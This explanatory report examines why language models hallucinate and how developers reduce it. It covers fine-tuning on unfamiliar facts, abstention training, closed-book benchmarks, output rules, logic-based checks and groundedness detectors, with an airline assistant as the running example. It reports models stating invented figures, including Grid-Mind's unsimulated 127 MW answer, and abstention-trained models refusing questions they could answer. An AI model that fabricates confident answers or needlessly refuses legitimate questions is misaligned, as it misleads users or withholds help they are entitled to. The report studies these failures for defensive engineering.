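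*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a world with both general rules and facts the rules can't predict. Storing the rules leaves a model less room for those facts. In the paper's experiments, adding examples that combined facts through rules did not necessarily help a model tell true individual facts from false ones, though larger models did better.

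This work suggests that continuing to add obscure facts to the training text may eventually make a model worse at recalling others. It doesn't show how many facts such as birthdays or fares a large commercial model can store.

### Training on fewer facts

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) tested a way to avoid that. They found that when the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold, it recalls fewer of them than it has room for. Uneven data makes this worse, because a few facts in ordinary text appear thousands of times and most appear once or twice, so much of the training goes to facts the model has already learned.

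The method in *Cram Less to Fit More* uses only the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each piece of text. A consistently high loss suggests that the model isn't learning a fact. The method limits the number of facts in the data and evens out how often the remaining ones appear. According to the paper's summary for general readers, it skips facts that take up space without being learnable and gives more emphasis to rare ones that the model can learn.

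This raised accuracy on partly artificial data to the limit of what the model could hold. Ye and colleagues then trained GPT2-Small, a 110-million-parameter model, from scratch on Wikipedia text with the facts marked. With their selection, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other named things as with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the text.

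The gain may be smaller for a large model. GPT2-Small is about one-sixtieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and there is less reason to leave any of Wikipedia out of the training data if a model can store most of it. A large model could still lack the capacity to store the far more numerous obscure facts on the web.

The headline result counts facts that the model got right, but doesn't show how the model responds when asked about a fact that the method removed. A model that has learned to give dates will probably give one anyway. Deleting every fact that appears once would bring the singleton rate to zero without making the model more accurate. The rate is a useful estimate only if the training text is a fair sample of what people ask about, and deleting those facts means it no longer is a fair sample.

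Training loss is also an unreliable measure of whether a fact is true. If half the pages about an airline give a refund limit of 30 days and half give 60, the loss stays high even though one of the figures is correct. A developer who selects facts by their training loss should first list the rare facts that users need, such as dangerous drug combinations, and keep them in the training data.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

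Fine-tuning a model on a question it can't answer from what it already knows may teach it the missing fact, but it also gives the model practice in stating an answer it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by how reliably the model could already answer them correctly: highly known, maybe known, weakly known and unknown. The higher the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data, the more the model hallucinated, and this harm appeared late in training. According to Kalai and colleagues, this kind of fine-tuning can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them only later, which is a reason to check the model during training and stop early.

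It is hard to know whether a real fact was already in a model's training data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half.

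Next, the researchers changed one type of fine-tuning question, such as questions about what a person studied, to ask about people the model had never read about. Test accuracy on that type fell by more than half. The model had read about all the people in the test, so the fine-tuning had made it worse at using facts it already had. Accuracy also fell on the other types of question and on a set of real questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database.

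The mix within each question type mattered. When some questions of a type still concerned familiar people, accuracy fell slowly at first as the share about unfamiliar people grew. When the researchers removed all the familiar people from that type, even a small number of unfamiliar ones severely reduced accuracy. An airline risks the same effect if it fine-tunes a model on 50 questions about a brand-new loyalty scheme and includes no questions about other loyalty schemes.

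Dang and colleagues traced part of the damage to attention, the process by which a model gives more weight to some words of its input than to others. After training on unfamiliar people, the model gave less weight to the name in the question. When the researchers added a penalty that kept attention from changing, accuracy fell less.

Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy more on tasks with similar wording than on tasks with the same meaning. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

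As a remedy, they tested putting some familiar examples at the end of fine-tuning. In the worst case, where all the earlier examples were unfamiliar, they made the last 20% of the data familiar. Accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on familiar examples, and accuracy on the Wikidata questions was slightly higher. Making just the last 5% familiar also helped. The same examples helped less when mixed in throughout training, so the order matters as well as the selection.

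This is easy to try, because the developer needs only a modest set of questions that the model already answers correctly. But Dang and colleagues did most of their work on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with checks on others of up to 32 billion. They also measured only correct answers, so the results don't show whether the familiar examples make a model more willing to abstain.

### Facts that a model invents during training

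Fine-tuning often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the score usually depends only on the final answer. Training can therefore reinforce a false statement in the reasoning when the final answer is right.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after writing that the mountain is in Arizona and then retracting the claim. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on two sets of factual questions and collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers. Depending on the model and the question set, 27–55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement.

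The researchers turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the model's own claim as one option. They gave the question to copies of the model saved before and after the training step that rewarded the claim. On average, the later copies chose the claim 4.83 percentage points more often. For claims the models made about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points, so the reward probably caused the difference.

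The models memorised claims they had retracted almost as strongly as claims they had not retracted. They also became less likely to abstain. After training had rewarded the false claim, they picked "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was the correct choice. A second round of training on the same questions did not weaken the memorised claims.

An increase of 4.83 points is modest, and picking a claim from a list is different from writing it without being shown it. But the models also became more likely to write the claims when answering the original questions. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in leading commercial models is unknown.

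The effect was strongest on questions that the models rarely answered correctly. One likely reason is that the training method gives a correct attempt more weight when the other attempts failed. This is useful in mathematics, where the rare success may contain a good strategy, but a model can't work out someone's birthday by reasoning. It seems sensible to exclude factual questions from reinforcement learning if the model almost never gets them right, although Atmakuru and Goyal leave remedies to later work. They did try a standard penalty for moving far from the model's starting point, but it reduced the effect by only 0.52 points.

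### Sorting examples and teaching the model to abstain

Before fine-tuning a model, a developer can test which facts it has already learned. Suppose the airline has 2,000 questions with answers written by its customer service staff. It asks the unmodified model each question ten times, in varied wording and without documents, and compares the replies with the staff's answers. The model has learned the facts it gets right every time, and probably hasn't learned those it never gets right. Questions with few possible answers need more care, since guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right.

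The airline can keep the examples the model knows and save some of them for the end of training. If the model doesn't know the fact in an example, the airline can drop the example, change the answer to "I don't know", or add the relevant page so that the model practises answering from a document. The last option is usually best for a RAG assistant, because it will have documents to answer from when it is in use, and the rules will change after training.

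The test measures agreement with the answer key, which may be wrong. If the key still gives the old 60-day limit and the model gives the current 30-day limit, the test will wrongly classify the fact as unknown to the model. If both give the same outdated answer, the example will pass as known and fine-tuning will reinforce the error. Someone should therefore check the key against the current rules before sorting the examples, starting with those where the model consistently gives a different answer.

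There is some evidence that relabelling works as intended. Kang and colleagues (2024), whose work Dang and colleagues summarise, found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. It gives a confident date if those answers were confident dates, and should tend to abstain if they were "I don't know".

The model may also refuse questions it could have answered. Guo and Li cite several studies in which models allowed to abstain still gave confident false answers and refused legitimate questions. Their theory implies that some trade-off is unavoidable when a model relies on limited memory for facts of this kind.

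A comparison of two OpenAI models gives an idea of the exchange. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones. Most of its refusals were justified. When the researchers told it to guess if unsure, it answered almost every question, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The models differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of abstention training. The questions are also very hard for models of this size, and on easier ones the same readiness to refuse would lose more correct answers.

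To limit needless refusals, the airline can pair each abstention example with a similar question that the model can answer. For example, the training set might answer "What is the refund limit for a pet's ticket?" with "I don't know" and "What is the refund limit for a standard ticket?" with the limit from the supplied page. Because the damage in Dang and colleagues' experiments spread through wording, the model could learn to refuse all refund questions if every one in the training set is answered with "I don't know".

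The airline should then test the fine-tuned model on new questions of both kinds, and count wrong answers and needless refusals separately. It also needs to repeat the sorting whenever it changes models, because an "I don't know" that was right for a small model would teach a larger one to refuse questions it can answer.

### Closed-book hallucination rates in late 2026

A closed-book test asks a model to answer from memory, without documents or web search. One of the most current is AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The firm released a harder version in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy.

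The page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of all answers that are wrong.

The lowest rates on the page are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest, at 8%. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B is too small to hold many facts, so its low rate shows mainly that it refuses when it doesn't know the answer.

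Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy on the list, at 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. Those figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be roughly 57%, despite its high accuracy.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most about 4% of all the questions incorrectly, a third of Fable 5.2's share, but it also answered fewer correctly. A company whose customers act on each answer might prefer a model like Gemini 4 Carbon, while a researcher who checks everything might prefer one like Fable 5.2, which answered more questions correctly.

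Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models had net scores only slightly above 0, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score is now 67, on a harder set of questions.

The questions are difficult and cover general professional knowledge, so the rates don't predict how often an airline's assistant will be wrong about refunds. A buyer can run the same kind of test on a few hundred questions from its own customers, including some that have no answer. It should ask for the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, because a single hallucination rate may not show that a model knows very little or almost never abstains.

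## Writing reasonableness rules for outputs

Training and fine-tuning leave some wrong answers, and the airline can't retrain the model it bought. But its staff know that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, and that every genuine booking reference is in the reservations system. A reasonableness rule turns a fact like these into a test that ordinary software can run on every answer, almost instantly and at very little cost.

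### Six kinds of rule

Suppose the airline allows refund requests within 30 days on a standard ticket and 14 days on a saver ticket, and charges a €50 cancellation fee. A customer has paid €420 for a standard ticket. The table gives one rule of each kind.

| Kind of rule | Rule | Answer it catches | Wrong answer it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type | The refund period is a whole number of days | "A few weeks" | "45 days" |
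| Range and unit | A refund is between 0 and 10,000 euros | "€42,000" or "$370" | "€400", when the airline owes €370 |
| Allowed values | The refund period is 14 or 30 days | "45 days" | "14 days" |
| Agreement between fields | The deadline is the booking date plus the refund period | Booked 1 March, 30 days, deadline 15 April | Booked 1 March, 14 days, deadline 15 March |
| Recalculated arithmetic | The refund is the fare minus the fee | €420 − €50 = €360 | €420 − €35 = €385 |
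| Existence in a database | The booking reference is in the reservations system | A reference the model made up | Another customer's reference |

Most of the missed answers are wrong only for this customer. A stricter rule could look up the fare on the booking and require the refund period for that fare, which would also catch "14 days". But software that can do this already has the correct refund period, so the airline may as well have it supply that number and let the model write the rest of the sentence.

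Existence rules are useful wherever models invent references. A legal assistant can look up each case it cites, but a real case that decided the opposite point will pass this check. A rule that checks products against a catalogue will also block a true answer about a product not yet listed, just as Alber and colleagues' medical screen flags true statements missing from its knowledge graph.

None of the six rules catches the invented policy "We refund pet tickets if the animal falls ill", because it contains no number, date or reference to test.

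The software also has to find the value in the answer. The model might write "30 days", "a month" or "until 31 March", and a program that looks for a number followed by "days" will recognise only the first. It is easier to have the model put each value in its own field.

### Constrained output formats

A developer can make a model fill in a form instead of writing free text. The form is usually in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and a schema lists the fields, their types and any permitted values. As the model writes, software blocks any word or symbol that would break the schema.

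According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, responses always follow the schema, so a model can't omit a required field or enter a value that isn't on a permitted list. Google's *Structured output* describes a similar feature for Gemini. With either feature, the format and allowed-value rules in the table need no separate check.

The schema doesn't ensure that the values are true. If it requires a whole number of days, 30 and 60 both pass. The software blog post *Structured Output Is Not Validated Output* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of an order whose status must be one of three values. The schema guarantees that the status is one of the three, but not that it matches what happened to the order.

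A badly designed schema can force a false answer. If the refund period must be 14 or 30, the model has to pick one for a pet's ticket, although no page covers pet tickets. Adding "not stated" as an option lets the model abstain. *Structured outputs create false confidence*, published by BoundaryML, which has its own structured-output tool, describes GPT-5.2 misreading a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas under a constrained format. Whatever caused that error, a schema that accepted only whole numbers would have made the right answer impossible.

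If the model writes both the fields and a message to the customer, the two can disagree. The airline can avoid this by checking the fields and then having ordinary software put them into a fixed sentence.

### Choosing the limits

A range is easy to write but hard to set well. Suppose the airline reviews 1,000 past answers that quoted a refund and finds that 950 were right and 50 were wrong. Most of the correct refunds were between €50 and €800, but a few large families and business-class passengers were due several thousand euros. These invented numbers show what different limits would have done:

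| Permitted refund | Wrong answers blocked (of 50) | Correct answers blocked (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| €0 to €10,000 | 5 | 0 |
| €20 to €2,000 | 15 | 19 |
| €50 to €800 | 30 | 95 |
| €0 to the amount this customer paid | 28 | 0 |

The widest range has a recall of only 10%. The narrowest has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, but because correct answers are much more common than wrong ones, 95 of the 125 answers it blocks are correct. Those 95 all concern customers with unusually small or large refunds, so the check would repeatedly block answers to these customers. The narrowest range also lets through 20 wrong answers because their amounts are ordinary.

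The last rule does almost as well as the narrowest range without blocking any correct answers, because its limit depends on the booking. It blocks a €450 refund on a €300 ticket and passes a €5,400 refund on a €6,000 one. It is usually worth looking for another field that could set the limit before tightening a range.

The safest limits for blocking an answer come from a law, a contract or physics. Limits drawn from past answers are better used to flag an answer for a person to review, since a rare true value may not have come up yet. The airline should test each range on answers that were not used to set it. If staff copy the limits from an outdated fare table, the rule will block the current figure.

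Engineers often set graded limits instead of a single cut-off. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an AI assistant for planning connections to the electricity grid. When it simulates a new connection, it requires voltages to stay within 5% of their normal level, or within 10% after a piece of equipment fails. It marks values very close to a limit as borderline. These rules test the simulated grid, so the assistant needed other defences for the numbers in the model's own replies.

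### Grid-Mind's invented power limit

Grid planners need to know how much extra demand the network can take at a given point, called a bus. While Shamseldein was developing the assistant Grid-Mind, a user asked it for the maximum load at bus 14 in a standard test network. The assistant's language model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 megawatts (MW) without running a simulation. The simulated limit was 3.9 MW.

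A range rule would probably have passed this answer of 127 MW, since Grid-Mind's own search for a limit can cover 0 to 500 MW. The right figure depends on the lines and equipment around bus 14, so checking the answer means calculating that figure.

Grid-Mind's calculator does this by repeated halving. It simulates a connection halfway up the range, moves to the lower half if the network fails or the upper half if it doesn't, and stops when the remaining range is under 1 MW. From 0 to 500 MW, this takes eight or nine steps. If the search for bus 14 used that range, the true limit could be from 3.9 to about 4.9 MW, still far below 127 MW. The method assumes that a network that fails at one load also fails at every higher load. If the results contradict this, the calculator scans the range at coarse intervals instead.

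After the error, Shamseldein added three defences. The first is an instruction in the prompt not to state specific figures for parts of the grid unless they come from a simulation in the conversation or a well-known published standard. The model can fail to follow it.

The second defence sends some capacity questions straight to the calculator. Fixed rules pick out questions that name a bus, such as "max capacity at bus 14", or that ask which bus has the most capacity. The software runs the search before the model is involved, so the model can't guess the answer. If the user hasn't said what they want to connect, the software prompts them for it. Shamseldein calls this defence bypass-proof for capacity questions, but a question worded in a way the rules don't cover would still go to the model.

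The third scans the finished reply for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and no simulation or other relevant tool has run in that turn, it leaves the number in place and adds a warning telling the user to request a simulation. It doesn't trace each number to its source, so if the model ran the calculator and then reported 39 MW instead of 3.9, the scan wouldn't add a warning.

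The test of these defences was very small. Shamseldein ran DeepSeek-V3 on eight capacity questions and two others, and DeepSeek-R1 on eight capacity questions, with and without the second and third defences. Both models used the calculator for every capacity question even without these defences, and the scanner found no invented numbers in either condition, so the test doesn't show that the defences prevent inventions. With the defences, DeepSeek-R1's average response time fell from 94 to 28 seconds.

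Better evidence supports a related rule, which makes Grid-Mind ask for any missing detail before it runs an assessment. Grid-Mind handled 13% of 15 incomplete requests correctly before Shamseldein tightened the rule, and 100% afterwards. But it also asked unnecessary questions about some complete requests, which accounted for most of its remaining errors on a wider set of 50 requests.

Shamseldein has not yet compared Grid-Mind's results with the reference studies that power companies use, so the "verified" 3.9 MW is only as reliable as the simulator. The approach still suits the airline, which can send every question about a refund period to a lookup in the current fare table and let the model answer questions that don't depend on a number.

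### Checking answers against a policy written in logic

Some policies have too many interacting conditions for a lookup table. Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a written policy into formal logic and tests answers against it. The service's documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, uses a parental leave policy as an example.

The employer uploads the policy, and language models turn it into variables and rules. One rule is that a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible for leave. A full-time employee with 18 months' service asks the employer's assistant whether they are eligible, and it says yes. Language models translate this exchange into the same variables, with full-time set to true, months of service set to 18, and the claim that the employee is eligible. A solver, which is a program that checks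 whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the claim with the rules. The rules prove the claim, so the result is "valid".

The result is "invalid" if the rules contradict the claim, and "satisfiable" if the claim could be true or false depending on a fact nobody has mentioned, such as how long the employee has worked there. It is "impossible" if the facts in the exchange contradict each other or the rules. The service only reports these results, so the employer's own software has to decide what to do with the answer.

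AWS distinguishes the accuracy of the logic from the accuracy of the translation. If the translation is correct, the solver's result follows from the rules. But language models do the translating, and AWS warns that they can make mistakes.

Output checks can go wrong when the policy is first translated into rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, mainly AWS staff, describes this happening with Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation turned the opening statement into a rule without exceptions. When an answer correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the check returned "impossible".

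They can also go wrong on each new answer. If a variable's description doesn't say that it is in months, the models may not convert "2 years" to 24. Details with no matching variable are left out. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student's claim to a homework extension might be judged valid even though the student admits the doctor's note is fake, because the policy has no variable for fake notes.

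To reduce these errors, three models translate each exchange separately, and the solver tests whether their translations mean the same thing. By default, all three have to agree, but they could still make the same mistake. And if the airline uploads its outdated page, the solver can prove that the refund period is 60 days even when the translation is perfect.

AWS advises against using the service to test raw values, such as whether a password meets certain requirements, because ordinary code does this better. Ordinary code would also be better for checking most of the rules in the airline's table.

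### What Amazon's 99% figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the general release of the service. AWS repeated the "up to 99%" figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, the figure applies when the translation is unambiguous.

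An and colleagues report 99.4% for what they call soundness, which is 100% minus wrong approvals as a share of all decisions. They tested the service on 563 questions and answers about written policies, three times each. Some answers were correct, and the researchers had made others faulty, for example by removing a condition. The default setting gave these results:

| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
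|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Faulty or unanswerable (558) | 10 | 548 |

Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions is 0.6%, hence 99.4%. But the service approved only 15% of the correct answers, and its verdict was right in only 42% of all decisions. A check that never approved anything would score 100% for soundness. If the airline blocked every answer that the service didn't approve, recall would be 98% and the false positive rate 85%. (An and colleagues treat an approval as the positive result, so the "recall" in their paper is 14.9% and the "false positive rate" is 1.8%.)

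An and colleagues argue that a bank or hospital should accept this trade, since a person can handle the unapproved answers or a model can revise them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers rated valid from 9% to 46%. The same service rated the answers, so the increase doesn't measure how many of the revised answers were true. Each check takes 5–15 seconds on average.

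The results suggest that translation is the weak point. With only one translation per answer, the service approved 317 correct answers and 27 faulty ones. Three AI judges that had to agree and used no formal logic performed similarly, approving 366 correct answers and 30 faulty ones. Much of the gain in soundness seems to have come from requiring the translations to agree, which also eliminated almost half of the correct approvals.

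Nobody had reviewed the translated policies in that test. People then spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's policy. Approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 out of 18. The test was small, and only about a third of the cases were new to the people who corrected the rules. Still, a buyer should budget for correcting the rules.

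Researchers have not solved the translation problem. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) finds that software can reliably check whether a formula is well formed, but describes checking its meaning as an open challenge. *FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes a method that certifies a translation if it is logically equivalent to at least one acceptable reading of the original sentence. This would catch some errors, but it can't always settle what the writer meant. For example, Ryanair's policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether this includes those who travelled anyway, so someone at the airline has to clarify it.

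### Why no guard can enforce "state only truths" perfectly

Better engineering can improve all of these checks. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* whether there are rules that no check could enforce perfectly. They define a guard as any program that reads a prompt and an output and either blocks the output or passes it. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

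They proved that, if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if an algorithm can take any text and always finish with a correct answer about whether the rule forbids it.

If an algorithm can decide, for any text, whether the rule forbids it, that algorithm can serve as the perfect guard. Conversely, a perfect guard can be used to build such an algorithm. The guard only has to be correct about outputs that the model can give to a particular prompt, so the algorithm must first find a prompt that can lead to the text. Since the model can produce any text, a search through prompts and the model's random choices will eventually find one. The guard's output for that prompt and text then shows whether the rule forbids the text.

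If the rule is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them with a list to get a perfect guard, which the theorem rules out.

The rules in the airline's table are decidable, given a fixed set of bookings and fares, and so is a list of banned phrases. The rule "State only truths" is not decidable, even for arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's work implies that no algorithm can correctly sort every statement about whole numbers, addition and multiplication into true and false. A guard that blocks all the false statements must therefore also block infinitely many true ones.

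Software can still check that €420 minus €50 is €370 with one calculation. A guard misses a wrong birthday because it lacks a complete table of birthdays, which would settle every such case, and not because of this limit. Most wrong answers in commercial products are probably like the birthday, where the check lacks the information it needs.

The theorem also doesn't determine how often a guard makes mistakes in practice, because the infinitely many errors could all be in texts that no customer ever sees. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule, and any fixed pattern of outputs, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. They don't give a general way to build it, and no such method can exist for an undecidable rule. Real systems also limit the length of an answer, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard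 exists in principle, but finding it may be impractical.

A vendor therefore can't truthfully promise a guard that passes every true statement and blocks every false one, but it can't use the theorem to excuse a high error rate either. Amer and colleagues recommend that a requirement based on meaning specify the tolerated error rate, the use it applies to, and the type of attacker it assumes. The type of attacker matters because someone looking for gaps can find errors that ordinary customers rarely meet. The airline could set an exact rule that every quoted refund period must match the fare table and, for everything else, a maximum error rate measured on real customer questions.

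## Checking an answer's claims against documents and repeated answers

A groundedness check compares the answer with the pages the assistant retrieved, so it can catch an invented policy on pet tickets that the airline's fixed rules would miss. If there are no retrieved pages, software can run the same question through the model several times and measure whether the answers agree. Neither method directly tests whether an answer is true.

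### Running "45 days" through a groundedness check

Suppose a customer with a standard ticket asks about refunds, and the assistant replies, "You can request a refund within 45 days of booking. We deduct a €50 cancellation fee and pay the rest back to your card." The retrieved page gives a limit of 30 days and a fee of €50, and doesn't mention cards.

The check first splits the reply into single claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "within 45 days" becomes "A customer with a standard ticket can request a refund within 45 days of booking". The check then finds the passage that best matches each claim, and a model decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. Many checkers reduce this to a support score between 0 and 1, which is low both for contradictions and for missing information. The scores in this table are invented:

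| Claim | Best passage | Verdict | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tickets allow refund requests within 45 days of booking | "Standard tickets: 30 days from booking" | Contradicts | 0.02 |
| The airline deducts a €50 fee | "A €50 cancellation fee applies" | Supports | 0.97 |
| The airline refunds the customer's card | None | Doesn't address | 0.15 |

The last step combines the scores by taking either their average or the lowest one. Here the average is 0.38 and the lowest is 0.02, so the reply would fail a check that requires 0.5 either way. In a longer reply, the two methods can give different results. If the 45-day claim came with nine others that each scored 0.97, the average would be about 0.88 and the reply would pass, although the lowest score would still be 0.02. Using the lowest score is safer when one wrong claim can cost a customer a refund, but every extra claim adds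 another chance of a false alarm.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a check that used fixed rules to split answers into claims and Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, to score each claim against the source. Of 6,921 claims, 1,206 overlapped text that people had marked as unsupported, and the check flagged 1,035 of them, a recall of 86%. It also flagged 1,549 of the other 5,715 claims, a false positive rate of 27%, so 60% of its flags were wrong. If those errors were independent, an answer with five supported claims would have a 79% chance of at least one false flag. All the claims came from answers that another detector had already flagged, so the rates may differ on ordinary answers.

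One weakness was the step that split answers into claims. The rules treated "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" as a single claim, although the source supported the 15 years but not the date. The check can give such a claim only one verdict, and deleting the claim also removes the supported half.

### Small classifiers, model judges and detectors that mark words

Developers use three main kinds of model to check whether a source supports an answer. A small classifier, such as MiniCheck, learns from examples to score whether a document supports a claim. A model judge is a general language model that is given the source and the answer and prompted to look for unsupported statements. A detector, such as LettuceDetect, marks the individual words in a sentence that lack support.

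Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, ran one check of each kind on the same 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset of natural errors that people marked by hand. About 35% of the answers contained something unsupported, so flagging every answer would give an F1 score (combining recall and precision) of 0.52.

| Checker | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | 0.52 | None |
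| MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter classifier | 0.58 | 131 milliseconds, on an older chip |
| Qwen2.5 3B as a judge | 0.24 | 41 milliseconds |
| LettuceDetect-large, a 396-million-parameter word marker | 0.79 | 81 milliseconds |

The set-up favoured LettuceDetect, which was trained on other RAGTruth answers with the same tasks, models and labelling rules. MiniCheck was trained on different data and is designed to check claims, but here it judged whole answers. The Qwen judge almost never reported an unsupported statement, but Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, and a better one might raise its score.

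Stronger judges do better. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a carefully written prompt, on RAGTruth's question-answering part. The judge caught 86% of the hallucinated answers, and 48% of its flags were right. A Mistral-7B model they fine-tuned as a detector caught 70%, and 64% of its flags were right. These results imply false positive rates of about 20% for the judge and 8% for the fine-tuned model. An airline might prefer the judge if its staff review flagged replies, or the fine-tuned model if it blocks them automatically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so a current judge would probably do better.

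Large judges are slower and cost more. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey estimates that a model judge costs $10–50 per 1,000 answers and human review costs over $1,000. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that most judges rely on leading models that take several seconds per check, which is too slow for a live guardrail. For financial answers, it instead proposes a 3-billion-parameter checker that gives its verdict in a single token.

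Asking a model for a verdict also leaves some of the information it has computed unused. Rathmayr and colleagues had a model read each answer with its source, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. With Qwen2.5 3B, this classifier ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random grounded one 88% of the time, compared with 66% when they asked the same model for a verdict. Combining a larger version with LettuceDetect raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.82. The model that reads the answer has to be open, but any model can write the answer.

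These scores depend heavily on how common errors are. On answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only about 10% of which were hallucinated, the combined detector's F1 was 0.56–0.58. When a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the detector's flags fall on correct answers, so a company with a good model should expect lower precision than the headline figures.

Detectors that mark the wrong words in an answer can sometimes work without a source document, because some answers, such as mathematical solutions, can be checked on their own. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter detector that scored 63.6 out of 100 at finding the wrong parts of faulty solutions to one set of problems. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger, scored 55.1. But the small detector wrongly marked about 5% of the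 text in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with those models.

### RAGTruth and artificial errors

RAGTruth, published by Niu and colleagues in 2024, contains nearly 18,000 answers from six models that were given questions to answer, text to summarise and structured records to turn into prose. In the test set, the share of hallucinated answers ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. Researchers still use RAGTruth in late 2026 because there are few alternatives. Chen and colleagues found only five earlier benchmarks based on retrieved documents, and some of those contain artificial errors or don't include the models' answers.

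The six models in RAGTruth all date from 2023, its text is in English, and its longest test input is under 3,000 tokens. A current model reading long contracts may make different mistakes. The dataset is also public, so a checker may have been pretrained on its answers.

A detector can look better than it is if answers about one document appear in both its training and test data. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) explains that such answers share wording and evidence, which lets the detector recognise the test cases. The effect isn't always large. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed this overlap in one test of their own detector, its score changed by only 0.003. Still, developers can easily avoid the overlap by keeping all the answers about one document in either the training data or the test data.

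Labelling natural errors is slow and difficult. Chen and colleagues' trained annotators, working alone, were right only about 77% of the time, so each answer needed several people. Many developers therefore create incorrect answers on purpose. For HaluEval, a 2023 dataset, researchers had GPT-3.5 write them.

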